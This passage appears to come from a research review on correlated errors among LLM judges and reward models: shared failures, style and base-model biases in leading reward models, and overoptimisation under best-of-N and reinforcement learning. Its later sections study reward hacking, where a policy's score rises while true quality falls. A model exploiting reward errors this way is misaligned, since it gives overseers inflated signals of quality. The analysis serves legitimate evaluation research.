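Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for the rest. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because a shared mistake counted as a correct answer. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, which got no credit for correctly answering questions the judge had missed.

Chen's study is the only one of these to focus on joint failure. It covers 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, a co-failure rate of 5.2%. Chen compared this with the rate that pairwise correlations would predict, assuming that each model has a hidden score on every problem and fails when the score falls below a threshold. The hidden scores were assumed to follow a joint normal distribution, with correlations chosen to match how often each pair of models failed together. This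 predicted a co-failure rate of about 2.3%, less than half the observed rate.

Such predictions depend heavily on which correlation is used. The hidden scores had an average correlation of 0.78, while the average φ was 0.53. A simpler version of the model that uses φ in place of the hidden correlation predicts a rate of 0.16%, which would make the real rate look 32 times higher than expected. An earlier version of Chen's analysis made this mistake.

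The excess depends on a small number of problems. The 95% confidence interval for the co-failure rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and the excess would disappear if nine of the 17 problems had faulty answer keys or misread answers. Chen guarded against this more carefully in a programming experiment by keeping only problems whose known solution passed the tests. All 18 models failed on 5 of the 63 problems, again more than pairwise correlations predicted, though five is a very small number.

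Question format also affects joint failure. Among 130 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, there were none that all 52 models missed. This would be expected even from random guessing, since 52 models guessing among four options would all miss a given question less than once in a million times. When Chen removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, all 18 failed on 10 of 79 questions. A panel of LLM judges graded the written answers, and the number of joint failures ranged from 3 to 19 depending on how many judges had to accept an answer as correct.

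### Evidence from panels of judges

Kohli's study tested nine LLM judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four tests were on language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. Each item in these three tests has labels from 100 people, and the majority label counts as correct. The fourth test used 1,000 pairs from RewardBench.

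| Test | Average φ | Effective number of judges | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong on about one item in 25,000. When the nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

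The winner's curse slightly inflates the best judge's lead, since Kohli identified that judge on the same items used to measure the lead. On RewardBench, though, the best judge beats the panel by 2.8 points, about four times the standard error of its own score. The panel scores lower because the weaker judges share enough mistakes to outvote the best one.

The result hardly depended on the instructions. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the output more random left the effective number on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Using fewer judges lowered it only slightly, to 1.96 for an average group of five.

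More recent models show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. In this respect they resemble reward models. The study used two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five graded the same 5,003 items, such as a student essay and one criterion for judging it, and the researchers compared their grades with human ones.

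The researchers took the 12 errors about which each decision model was most confident from each of seven datasets with graded scales, 84 errors per model. They then checked how often the LLM judges had given the same wrong grade:

| Decision model | LLM verdicts that repeated the error | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected figures are high because they account for the judges' shared strictness. They reflect how often each LLM judge gave that same wrong grade to other items with the same criterion and human grade, so the judges' general tendency to grade more harshly than people can't explain the difference.

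Confident errors are an extreme sample, but the LLM judges also repeated the wrong grade more often than expected across all of Jev's errors. The excess was 19 to 34 points on six of the datasets and 9 points on the seventh, a set of learner essays. The Decider's confident errors on those essays were an exception and were repeated no more often than expected.

### Shared difficulty

Evaluators can have correlated errors simply because some items are harder than others. Suppose half of the items are easy, with every judge wrong on 5% of them, and half are hard, with every judge wrong on 35%. Within each half, the judges err independently. Each judge is wrong on 20% of all items, and two judges are wrong together on 6.25%, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent across all items. This gives a φ of 0.14, which makes nine judges equivalent to only 4.2 independent ones. Leaked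 test items could have a similar effect, since they are very easy for every model that has memorised them.

Whether more judges would help depends on why their errors are correlated. In this example, a majority vote of nine is wrong on about 9% of items, and the error falls towards zero as the panel grows because most judges are right even on hard items. This happens even though the effective number could never exceed 7.1. If the judges instead shared a mistaken belief, adding more judges with the same belief would not reduce the error.

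Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on the two kinds of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues used. They fitted a model from educational testing that jointly estimates each language model's ability and each item's difficulty. Once they allowed items to differ in difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

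That doesn't settle the matter, because their estimates of difficulty came from the same language models. If all of the models share a mistake, the method classifies the item as hard and no longer counts the mistake as correlation. When the researchers fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone, which probably have a lot in common, the models appeared almost uncorrelated. The correlation among them reappeared when the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that any pattern of joint errors can be attributed to difficulty if difficulty is defined flexibly enough.

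Jo and colleagues conclude that they can't distinguish difficulty from shared error on one of the two leaderboards. The other leaderboard has more varied models, and the remaining differences there followed model families and developers instead of subjects, so they conclude that some of the shared error is real.

Kohli avoided the circularity by measuring difficulty independently of the judges, using disagreement among the 100 human annotators. Shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement lowered the average φ on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty of this kind explains only a small part of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. However, different items may be hard for people and for language models, so some shared difficulty could remain in these figures.

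### Wrong labels and human disagreement

Wrong labels also look like shared mistakes. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, nine perfect judges would all score 95% and be marked wrong on the same items. φ and the effective number of judges would both be 1. The problem gets worse as judges improve, because wrong labels make up a growing share of their apparent errors.

There is some evidence that wrong labels aren't a major problem on RewardBench. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) took 50 of the items that its ten best reward models most often got wrong and had doctoral students in language processing relabel them, with three students per item. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 98% of the items. Because the sample is small, the wrong-label rate among these often-missed items could still be as high as about 10%, but wrong labels are unlikely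 to explain most of the correlation that Kohli found on RewardBench.

Errors in human ratings have a similar effect on numerical scores. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that random error in the measure of true quality looks exactly like an error shared by all the evaluators. Suppose two evaluators have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, and the human ratings also contain random error with a variance of 1. Subtracting the same human rating from both scores puts the same error into both results, so the measured correlation is 0.5 rather than 0. Error in the human ratings probably accounts for some of the 0.65 in Kim and colleagues' résumé test. Two measures of quality with unrelated errors would solve the problem, but they are hard to find for open-ended answers.

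Sometimes no label is clearly right because people disagree. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third with the most human disagreement, and on 22 no label had the support of half the annotators. Rao and Callison-Burch's results have the same problem. Several people graded 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors and disagreed on 62 of them. The 96.0% figure therefore comes largely from items on which a reasonable person might have agreed with the judges. Even so, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human grades, and teams would get much the same verdict from any of them.

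### The comparison with human annotators

Kohli also estimated the effective number for people at 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. These estimates are roughly twice the figure for the LLM judges, but the comparison favours people.

The estimate draws ten of the 100 labels for each item at random, which treats annotators as interchangeable. A real panel of ten people with similar training might share habits that random sampling would miss. A more serious problem is that the correct label is the majority view of the same annotators, so a mistake that most of them make counts as the right answer. It never appears as a shared human error, and LLM judges that avoid it appear to be wrong together. The estimate is therefore evidence that LLM judges tend to depart from the human consensus together, but not that people share fewer mistakes about the truth.

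### Cleverer ways to count votes

If some judges are better or more independent than others, weighting their votes might recover the lost accuracy. Kohli tried three methods, including Dawid–Skene, a standard technique for combining annotators' labels. It estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without using the correct labels. Dawid–Skene lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. The technique assumes that judges err independently given the true label, so it can overestimate the reliability of judges who make the same errors.

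The other two methods did use correct labels to set the weights. Weighting judges by accuracy changed the results by at most 0.2 points. Choosing weights from the correlations between judges raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation is stronger than the results support. Giving all the weight to one judge is also a weighting scheme, and on RewardBench, using only the best judge would have closed about 40% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges. The methods failed to find these weights, and a team would need its own labelled test to identify the best judge.

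Rao and Callison-Burch also found no clear gain from pooling verdicts. They then had a decision model handle the items it was confident about and sent the rest to an LLM judge in the same price class as those in the main test. Even with the confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

### What is missing for reward models

Almost all of this evidence is about language models that answer questions or write verdicts. No published study appears to report φ or a co-failure rate for the leading public reward models, so nobody can say how many independent votes the top five models on a leaderboard amount to.

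The closest measurement comes from Afrin and Shihab, who calculated the effective number of independent evaluators from numerical scores. A panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent evaluators. But they used another learned evaluator as the measure of true quality, so its errors appear as errors shared by the panel. If that evaluator's errors had 1.25 times the variance of each panel member's, four fully independent evaluators would also have produced a figure of 1.5. This is a realistic concern, because the scores from two such stand-ins for true quality had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

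There are also indirect signs of shared error. Most of the reward models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* preferred gender stereotypes, which suggests that they err in the same direction on at least one subject. The results for Jev and the Decider show that an evaluator that produces only numbers can still repeat the mistakes of LLM judges. Neither finding gives a value of φ for reward models.

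Researchers could easily measure correlated error by running public reward models on the same test set and recording which items each model gets right or wrong. Both φ and the co-failure rate can be calculated from those records. RewardBench would suit this better than RewardBench 2, because LLM judges supplied some of RewardBench 2's labels and their mistakes could be mistaken for errors that the reward models share.

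## Why reward models make the same mistakes

Skywork-Reward-V2 (Liu et al., July 2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on highly similar data. Most of the leading models belonged to the first Skywork series or were other developers' variations on it.

The count combines two possible causes of shared mistakes: using the same base model and using the same preference data. Two other possible causes are using the same AI labellers and tuning to the same benchmarks. Shared origins alone don't prove that models make the same mistakes, so evidence for each cause must come from comparisons in which only that cause varies.

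### A shared taste for elaborate answers

RM-Bench's hard comparisons, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, show a shared bias most clearly. A reward model that ignored style and couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would score 50%, so a score below that means something is steering it towards the wrong answers.

A simple model separates the effect of style from the effect of correctness. Suppose the right answer's score minus the wrong one's is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average gap is c when the styles match. An elaborate style adds s to an answer's score, so the average gap is c + s in the easy comparisons, where the right answer has that style, and c − s in the hard ones, where the wrong answer has it. For Skywork's Gemma model, the accuracies of 88.9% on easy comparisons, 71.9% on matched ones and 42.1% on hard ones correspond to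 average gaps of 1.22, 0.58 and −0.20. So c is 0.58, and s, which is half the distance between the easy and hard gaps, is 0.71, meaning that an elaborate style raises this reward model's score more than being right does.

The accuracies below are from Liu and colleagues, and the last two columns apply the same calculation to each model:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness (c) | Style (s) |
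|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.1 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B, v0.2 | 94.3 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9 | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2 | 93.1 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
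| InternLM2-20B | 90.2 | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 89.0 | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.64 | 0.39 |

Four models that score between 93 and 95 on RewardBench fall below 50% on the hard comparisons. Style outweighs correctness for three of them, but that doesn't explain the result for the fourth, Skywork's Llama model (v0.2). A model that favors elaborate answers should score higher on the easy comparisons than on the normal ones, and this one scores lower. A different team, Liu and colleagues at RM-Bench, tested its predecessor, v0.1, which scored 89.0% on the easy comparisons and 46.6% on the hard ones. Something besides style may have affected the v0.2 result.

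Some lower-ranked models did better, but their lead depends on who ran the test. InternLM2-20B scored 62.8% in Skywork's run but only 50.7% in the RM-Bench team's, while OffsetBias, whose developers trained it on data meant to counter such biases, scored 56.9% and 50.2%. Thirteen of the models in the RM-Bench team's top 20 scored below 50%. One model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, leaned the other way, towards plainer answers. It is a chat model that the team used as a reward model, and it scored 69.4% on the hard comparisons and 57.5% on the easy ones.

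These accuracies show that several models lean in the same direction. They don't show exactly how often the models fail together, but they do set a minimum. The LDL model is wrong on 54.5% of hard comparisons and Skywork's Gemma model on 57.9%. These add up to 112.4%, so both models must be wrong on at least 12.4% of the comparisons. If their errors were independent, the overlap would be about 32%, and a shared bias toward style would push it higher. RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, so it can't show whether the models also share a bias toward flattery.

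### Common base models

Training on preference pairs changes only part of what a reward model inherits from its base model. Where the pairs are uninformative, its scores may still depend on associations the base model learned from its pretraining text.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked directly for such leftovers. They had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies (128,000 to 256,000 words and word fragments) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to versions of "love", and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 gave them to "freedom".

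In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was a general pattern. They used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words concern individual achievement, such as "success", and "communion" words concern relationships, such as "friends". Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. On average, a Gemma model's ten highest-scoring tokens included five about communion and none about agency, while a Llama model's included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

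The same difference exists in the language models themselves, before any preference training. In all 21 pairings of seven Llama models with three Gemma models, the Llama model gave "freedom" a higher probability than the Gemma model did, and the Gemma model gave "love" a higher probability.

To isolate the cause, the team then trained its own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On Skywork's v0.2 dataset, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped. Changing the dataset made little difference, but using more data helped, and closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. After that many pairs, reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma. A large gap also remained between two existing reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, after more than 630,000 pairs. However,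 their training method is designed to preserve the base model's language abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

This is strong evidence that reward models inherit preferences from their base models, but weaker evidence that they share errors, since neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer. An inherited preference becomes a shared error only when it leads several models to choose a worse response. The controlled experiments also used small models and at most 106,000 pairs, so they can't show how much inheritance remains after training on the 26 million pairs used for Skywork's V2 models. The base model still has some effect at that scale, since the V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B beats the one built on Qwen3 8B despite the same data.

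### Common preference data

Reward models trained on the same preference pairs learn from the same labelling errors and the same accidental patterns in the labels. For example, if the chosen response is usually the longer one, every model trained on the dataset may learn to favour longer responses.

Liu and colleagues tested the influence of data by training one reward model on each of 39 public datasets with the same method. The models' average scores across seven benchmarks ranged from 44.8 to 69.4, and their strengths differed. The two trained on Chatbot Arena votes agreed best with human votes on the PPE benchmark, at 67.1% and 69.4%, but averaged 55.6% and 58.4% on RM-Bench. The ten models with the best overall averages all scored above 70% on RM-Bench.

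RM-Bench found something similar with four datasets cut to 60,000 pairs each. Chatbot Arena votes again produced the lowest score, perhaps because the voters like elaborate answers and their votes pass this taste on. But the datasets also cover different subjects, so style may not be the only reason.

A smaller experiment by the Skywork team comes closer to measuring shared errors. The team used different reward models to decide whether to keep the label on an existing preference pair or to reverse it, and then asked people whether they agreed:

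| Reward model making the decision | People agreed with keeping | People agreed with reversing |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 57% |
| First-generation Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both of these together | 71% | 60% |
| "Gold" model, trained on human-verified pairs | 84% | 88% |
| Gold model plus the best model so far | 86% | 92% |

The first two models have different base models but the same preference data. If their errors were independent, requiring both to agree would have been much more reliable than trusting either one. People would then have agreed with about 79% of the joint decisions to keep a label and 76% of those to reverse one, assuming 60% of the original labels were correct. The actual figures were no better than those of the Gemma model alone. Some pairs are hard to judge, which could explain some of the shared errors, but a second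 base model added little when the data stayed the same.

### How Skywork-V2's data pass on earlier judgements

The V2 data show how one generation of reward models can shape the next. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and reduced them to 26 million in two stages.

The first stage began with the 80,000 pairs of the v0.2 dataset. People verified some of the labels, and language models verified others. The team trained a reward model on the labels from the language models, tested it on those from people, and searched the unverified pool for pairs similar to the ones the model got wrong. Language models then labelled these pairs, guided by examples that people had already judged. The team repeated this eight times and collected about a million pairs.

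The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. If the best reward model from the first stage gave a pair's existing label a probability above 50%, the team kept the label without further checks. Otherwise, language models decided. A second filter kept pairs whose labels agreed with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model. About five million pairs passed this filter without any new labelling.

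Such a filter catches most of a labeller's random mistakes but misses many of those that the reward model shares. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs have the wrong label and that the reward model is 80% accurate. If its errors are independent of the labeller's, the filter will keep about 20 of the wrong labels. If both favour long answers, it may keep 60. Those 60 pairs then become training data for the next reward model, which learns the same preference from more examples.

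Earlier judgements could enter the V2 data by several routes. ArmoRM's scores had determined some labels in Skywork's first dataset. ArmoRM's developers had trained it on Preference 700K, which the V2 team also used in its first stage. A mistake in Preference 700K could therefore reach the new models both directly and through ArmoRM, although nobody has traced a particular mistake from that dataset to the new models.

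### What human labels correct

Human checks were the main protection against this, although people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the final dataset. When the team repeated the first stage with only language models and the best reward model as filters, the average benchmark score after eight rounds was 74.2, compared with 79.0 with human guidance. Adding the rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the score to 83.0 when people had guided the decisions about which pairs to reverse, but only to 74.5 when they had not.

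The improvement came more from careful checking than from annotators' own preferences. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the starting model's score by 0.4 points. Those who also received a description of what a good answer should contain raised it by 1.1, and those who followed the full procedure, using search engines and language models to check facts and code, raised it by 3.2.

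The human labels aren't fully independent of AI judgements, because annotators could consult GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several other models before making the final decision themselves. If all of these models accepted a false claim, an annotator might accept it too. The team also had fewer than 20 annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper. Any habits they shared would have affected the gold model and, through it, the decisions about millions of other pairs.

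### Common AI labellers

Many public preference datasets take their labels from a language model. If a labelling model rates confident answers above careful ones, every reward model trained on its labels learns to do the same, even when the base models and datasets differ.

The Skywork team saw signs of such bias when it inspected early labels. The language models it used had strong and differing leanings, so the team combined the verdicts of several, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and models from the Llama and Qwen families. Combining verdicts reduces the errors particular to each model but not the errors they share, and LLM judges often share errors. Without human guidance, the language models agreed with the human-verified labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. Human curation and similar examples judged by people raised these figures to 93% and 84%.

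People working without AI tools agreed with the verified labels on 81% and 76% of pairs. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the annotators who made those labels used AI tools.

A reward model can differ from its labellers. The language models that labelled the V2 data averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks when voting together, close to the standard V2 Llama model's 85.8. But the labellers did better on JudgeBench's hard questions (87.8 to 80.0) and worse on RM-Bench (89.0 to 92.8). The labellers had worked with human examples while labelling, which may explain some of the difference.

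The evidence that AI labelling causes reward models to share mistakes is weaker than the evidence for base models or preference data. To isolate its effect, a researcher would have different language models label the same pairs, train the same base model on each set of labels, and check which mistakes the resulting reward models shared. The Skywork experiments varied the amount of human guidance instead, so they show that purely automatic labels are worse, but not that they cause reward models to make the same mistakes.

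### Tuning to the same benchmarks

Developers who compete on one leaderboard choose data and settings that raise the same score. Their models may then become similar in whatever the benchmark tests, including its accidental patterns, and the developers have no incentive to fix faults that it doesn't test.

The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues seems at first to support this. The researchers measured how similarly each pair of reward models ranked the one-word answers, then tried to predict that similarity from the models' base model, developer, size and RewardBench rank. Closeness in RewardBench rank was by far the best predictor, and together with a shared base model it explained 80% of the variation in similarity.

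However, the three highest-ranked models in this sample were all built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the next three on Llama 3.1 8B, so models with similar ranks may resemble one another because they share a base model. Good models may also resemble one another because they are right about the same things. With only ten models, the study can't separate these effects from the effect of tuning.

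A more suggestive case in Skywork's results is QRM-Gemma-2-27B, another developer's reward model with the same base as Skywork's first Gemma model but a modified training method. It scored slightly higher than the Skywork model on RewardBench (94.4 to 93.8) and RewardBench 2 (76.7 to 75.8), but much lower on RMB (53.4 to 69.5) and JudgeBench (57.5 to 65.2). Tuning to one family of benchmarks would produce this pattern, but this is a single model, and its developer's aims can't be inferred from the scores.

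Sensitivity to rewording may be another symptom of tuning to the leaderboard. Wu and colleagues tested ten leading models on altered RewardBench items, and all ten lost accuracy. But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because standard training also seems to produce fragile models. When Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model, its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning.

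Training can also reduce the problem. The researchers added a term that made the model give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase, and the drop in chat accuracy shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9. The model also became steadier under other alterations, such as typing errors. Chat accuracy on the original RewardBench items fell slightly, from 93.6% to 90.5%, so a developer who cared only about that benchmark would have rejected the change.

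### Which errors are shared and which are not

Some faults appear in reward models built on different base models. In Christian and colleagues' 2025 study, the two models from one developer mostly differed in which answers to the "greatest thing" question they scored lowest. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model mainly to fragments of computer code. But both also ranked ordinary words for minority groups, such as "blacks" or "homosexuals", near the bottom. The researchers suggest that these words appear more often in the unsafe, rejected responses in preference data, so the models learn to penalize the words themselves.

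Reward models also tend to overrate common words. In reply to a question about the "best" thing ever, all ten models gave higher scores to more frequent words. Much of this effect arose because positive words are common in English. Controlling for that left the effect in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The remaining effect may come from the base model's original training, which rewards predicting likely words.

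Reward models are often poor at judging whether a response follows a precise instruction, such as answering without the letter "u". In Malik and colleagues' table, ten reward models from several developers score between 35% and 45% in this domain, where guessing would give 25%. A team that replaced one of these models with another would still have this weakness, although low scores don't prove that the models fail on the same prompts.

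In other domains the models have different strengths. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, for example, scores 97.6% on staying on the question and 68.8% on factuality, while a 70-billion-parameter model that Malik and colleagues trained from the same Llama generation scores 86.5% and 81.3%. The models also differ in their values, as with "love" and "freedom". Leading models share a preference for gender stereotypes on one test, but *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* found that the direction of gender bias differed between models on another.

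Benchmarks often rank the same reward models differently. Among the 24 older reward models with numerical outputs in Skywork's full results, RewardBench scores correlate at 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores, but at only 0.05 with RMB scores and −0.03 with agreement with human votes on PPE. Leaving out QRM-Gemma-2-27B, the most extreme case, raises the last two correlations only to about 0.2. Two reward models with nearly equal RewardBench scores can therefore make quite different mistakes elsewhere.

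## What optimisation does to a shared error

If a mistake shared by many reward models affects only a few responses, it hardly changes the models' benchmark scores. It matters much more when a team keeps only the highest-scoring responses, because overrated responses are more likely to be kept.

Suppose that 99% of a policy's responses vary in quality around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a reward model scores them exactly right. The other 1% are confident false answers with a quality of −1, and the reward model gives each of them a 5. Its average error is only 0.06, and it would put about 98% of random pairs in the right order. Best-of-N selection then gives these results:

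| Responses sampled (N) | Chance of picking a false answer | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.25 | 1.36 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.60 | 0.76 |
| 256 | 92% | 4.83 | −0.71 |

With 256 responses to choose from, the team does worse than picking one at random, even though the average score has risen at every step. A second evaluator would reveal the problem if it scored the false answers correctly, but if it overrated the same answers, it would also show an improvement.

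### The overoptimisation curves

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's score keeps rising after its true quality has stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with its scores, held back a tenth for testing, and trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

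The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described it as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the gain fades. The reinforcement learning formula doesn't hold very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite. For best-of-N, where N is the number of responses, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

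The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 responses, with a gold score of 1. With sixteen responses, the gold score is 90% of that peak. If β falls to 0.2, the peak moves to about 1,400 responses and rises to 1.25.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. Penalising drift from the starting policy had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn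 this may depend on their settings.

The gold model and the proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues caution that correlation between reward models may limit how well the experiment's results transfer to real settings. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate an answer, the experiment counts their shared mistake as quality. The curves therefore show only the harm from errors that the two models don't share.

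Gao and colleagues also estimated the gain from replacing the reward model during training with one trained on fresh feedback. If α and β stay the same, using k reward models in turn, each for an equal distance, adds β × d × ln k to the gold score. With the illustrative values above and d = 4, four reward models would raise the gold score from 2.6 to 4.0. A team that trains against one downloaded model throughout does not get this gain.

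### What later work confirmed and changed

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula still fitted well. Correcting for response length didn't remove the problem.

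*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under best-of-N, expected true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem therefore allows steady improvement, although the paper describes reward hacking as inevitable. If quality has risen and then begun to fall, sampling more responses can't raise it again.

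The researchers propose selecting less aggressively with "soft" best-of-N, which picks a response at random but favours higher-scoring ones. The best selection strength is the point at which score and true quality are no longer correlated among the responses it would pick. In a simulation where the reward model was wrong only about its top-scoring 5% of responses, soft best-of-N raised true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

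They also trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, on labels from AlpacaRM, a public reward model that they treated as the measure of true quality. Some showed the rise and fall, and some were at odds with AlpacaRM from the start. Models this small can't show how soon the decline would begin with a leading public reward model, which may be a hundred times larger.

Finding the right strength of selection requires some measurements of true quality, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from an LLM judge or a more powerful reward model. If that evaluator shares the original reward model's errors, the chosen strength will tend to be too high.

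In steering experiments with Skywork-Reward-V2 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, Tejaswi and colleagues varied the number of adjustments at each stage of writing. Up to three or four adjustments generally improved both the Skywork and LMUnit scores. Beyond four, the LMUnit score fell sharply, while the Skywork score on prompts from RewardBench 2 kept rising until about the fifth.

Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives are harmless, but long training weakens this protection. The proof in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* requires the probability of these answers to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

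### How fast the overstatement can grow

To see how much of an error survives a second opinion, it helps to split each evaluator's score into three parts:

score = quality + shared error + individual error

An evaluator's error on a response includes a shared error, which all the evaluators make, and an individual error, which only that evaluator makes. Afrin and Shihab also allow an evaluator to score every response to a prompt too high or too low by the same amount, but that can't change which response scores highest, so it is left out here.

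A team that picks the best of K candidates by score will usually overstate the quality of its choice. The overstatement is the chosen response's total error, z, measured from its average. Afrin and Shihab limit how large it can be on average, using a number v that controls how often large errors occur. For every number t, v must satisfy

average of e^(t × z) ≤ e^(t² × v / 2)

If the errors follow a normal distribution, v is simply their variance. The proof then takes four steps:

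1. The chosen response's error can't exceed the largest error among the K candidates.
2. For any positive t, e^(t × largest error) can't exceed the sum of e^(t × z) over all the candidates, because the largest error is one of the terms. The average of that sum is at most K × e^(t² × v / 2).
3. The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. Taking logarithms and dividing by t therefore gives: average largest error ≤ (ln K)/t + t × v/2.
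4. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 × ln K / v), which gives

average overstatement ≤ √(2 × v × ln K)

The bound grows slowly. The table compares it with the actual overstatement when quality and error are independent and normal, each with a variance of 1:

| Candidates (K) | Upper bound | Actual overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 1.66 |
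| 256 | 3.33 | 2.00 |

The actual figures are lower because part of the winning response's high score usually comes from real quality. On average, the winning response's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the bound. That limit is even looser. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 settings, the average shortfall never exceeded 12% of the limit.

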